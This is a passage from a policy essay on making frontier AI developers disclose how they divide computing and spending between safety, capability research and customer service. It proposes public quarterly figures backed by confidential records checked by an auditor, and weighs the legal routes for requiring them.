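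A yearly safety share would reveal little about how a developer builds its models. Fortnightly figures are riskier, because rivals could infer from a sudden rise in capability research that a large training run had begun. A developer could give the fortnightly figures to its auditor and publish a quarterly average. Fist and colleagues think that the commercial concerns about sharing information on research automation are manageable and that the public interest outweighs them. But thezvi observes that even developers willing to let in outside evaluators have found it costly to protect their intellectual property, and have not given the full access they promised.

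It is harder to answer the complaint that spending is a weak guide to safety, and Gan's model shows a further weakness. It begins with a lab that puts 50 percent of its computing into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. The lab can double its safety share by taking 5 points from either of the other two uses:

| Source of the extra safety computing | Capability research | Safety | Customers |
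|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Capability research | 45% | 10% | 45% |

Both changes produce the same safety share. In the first case, the lab's models become more capable on the original schedule. In the second, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives but also exposes people to the models at each level for longer. Someone who saw only the 10 percent figure could not tell which change had happened. Developers should therefore publish how they divide all their computing power, as Dean and Larsen propose.

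Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. With a common definition, anyone could use the full division to see how far a developer was from that level. A regulator should publish the figures beside serious incidents and test results, so that a company can't present a large budget as proof that its models are safe.

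A developer might also challenge the disclosure duty as compelled speech under the First Amendment. However, a neutral, clearly defined figure should be easier to defend than the "conflict free" statement that a court struck down.

### A public figure with confidential records behind it

A law could have developers publish a few headline figures and give the details only to a regulator and an auditor. H.R. 8094 already works roughly this way, because some information would go on the developer's website and some would stay with the FTC. For safety spending, the two layers might be:

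| Public, every quarter | Confidential |
|---|---|
| Shares of computing for safety, mixed, capability and customer work | Logs of individual jobs |
| Safety staff and total safety spending | Pay and cost of each project |
| Estimated error and unresolved discrepancies | Evidence for each classification |
| Short descriptions of randomly chosen projects | Full project records and the location of chips |

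The main reason to require separate documents is that their readers need different things. A hospital director who fears an AI-assisted attack can use the share of spending that goes to safety and compare it with last year's, but has no use for millions of log entries. An auditor needs those entries to catch companies relabelling other work as safety. If a law required one document for both, companies would press for a vague version that protected their secrets, and the auditor would have less to check.

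Lifland considers the audit essential and public disclosure only desirable. That is reasonable if the aim is to enforce a limit on research, since the enforcer can read the confidential records. It is less convincing if the aim is to inform people who might be harmed, because they would have to rely on officials to notice a shortage of safety work and act on it. The EU's code of practice already leaves them in roughly that position.

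There are good arguments against dividing the information into a public layer and a confidential one. Outsiders could not reproduce the headline figure, so they would have to trust the auditor, whom the developer would probably choose and pay. Journalists who could not see the underlying records could also misread a percentage, as some seem to have done with Anthropic's 12 percent. And companies would have a reason to keep asking the regulator to make awkward items confidential.

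The worst outcome would be for developers to keep publishing headline spending figures after the checks on them had stopped. A government that wanted to save money could cut the staff who reviewed the confidential records, and the figures would still look verified. By contrast, the Census Bureau's pollution survey visibly ended when it lost its funding, so nobody mistook the missing data for a good result. A law could help keep unchecked figures from looking verified by requiring each disclosure to name the auditor, give the date of the last full check and carry the label "unaudited" if that check was more than a year old.

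The law could also limit how long the details stay secret. Records of which chips ran which experiments may be valuable to rivals now, but much less so in three years, when the models involved will be obsolete. Releasing the records then, with security details removed, would let independent researchers recalculate the figures developers had published. Developers would therefore know that outsiders could eventually detect an inflated safety share.

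These safeguards make the layered design better than publishing everything or nothing, but they depend on the legal basis. The FTC could collect the confidential records with its current orders, but it would struggle to publish each company's figure without new authority. The SEC could publish the headline figures of listed developers, but it has no staff trained to judge whether an experiment concerns safety. A frontier AI law could create both layers and cover private companies. It could also require listed developers to repeat the headline figures in their SEC filings. Investors could then sue if a false figure had cost them money.
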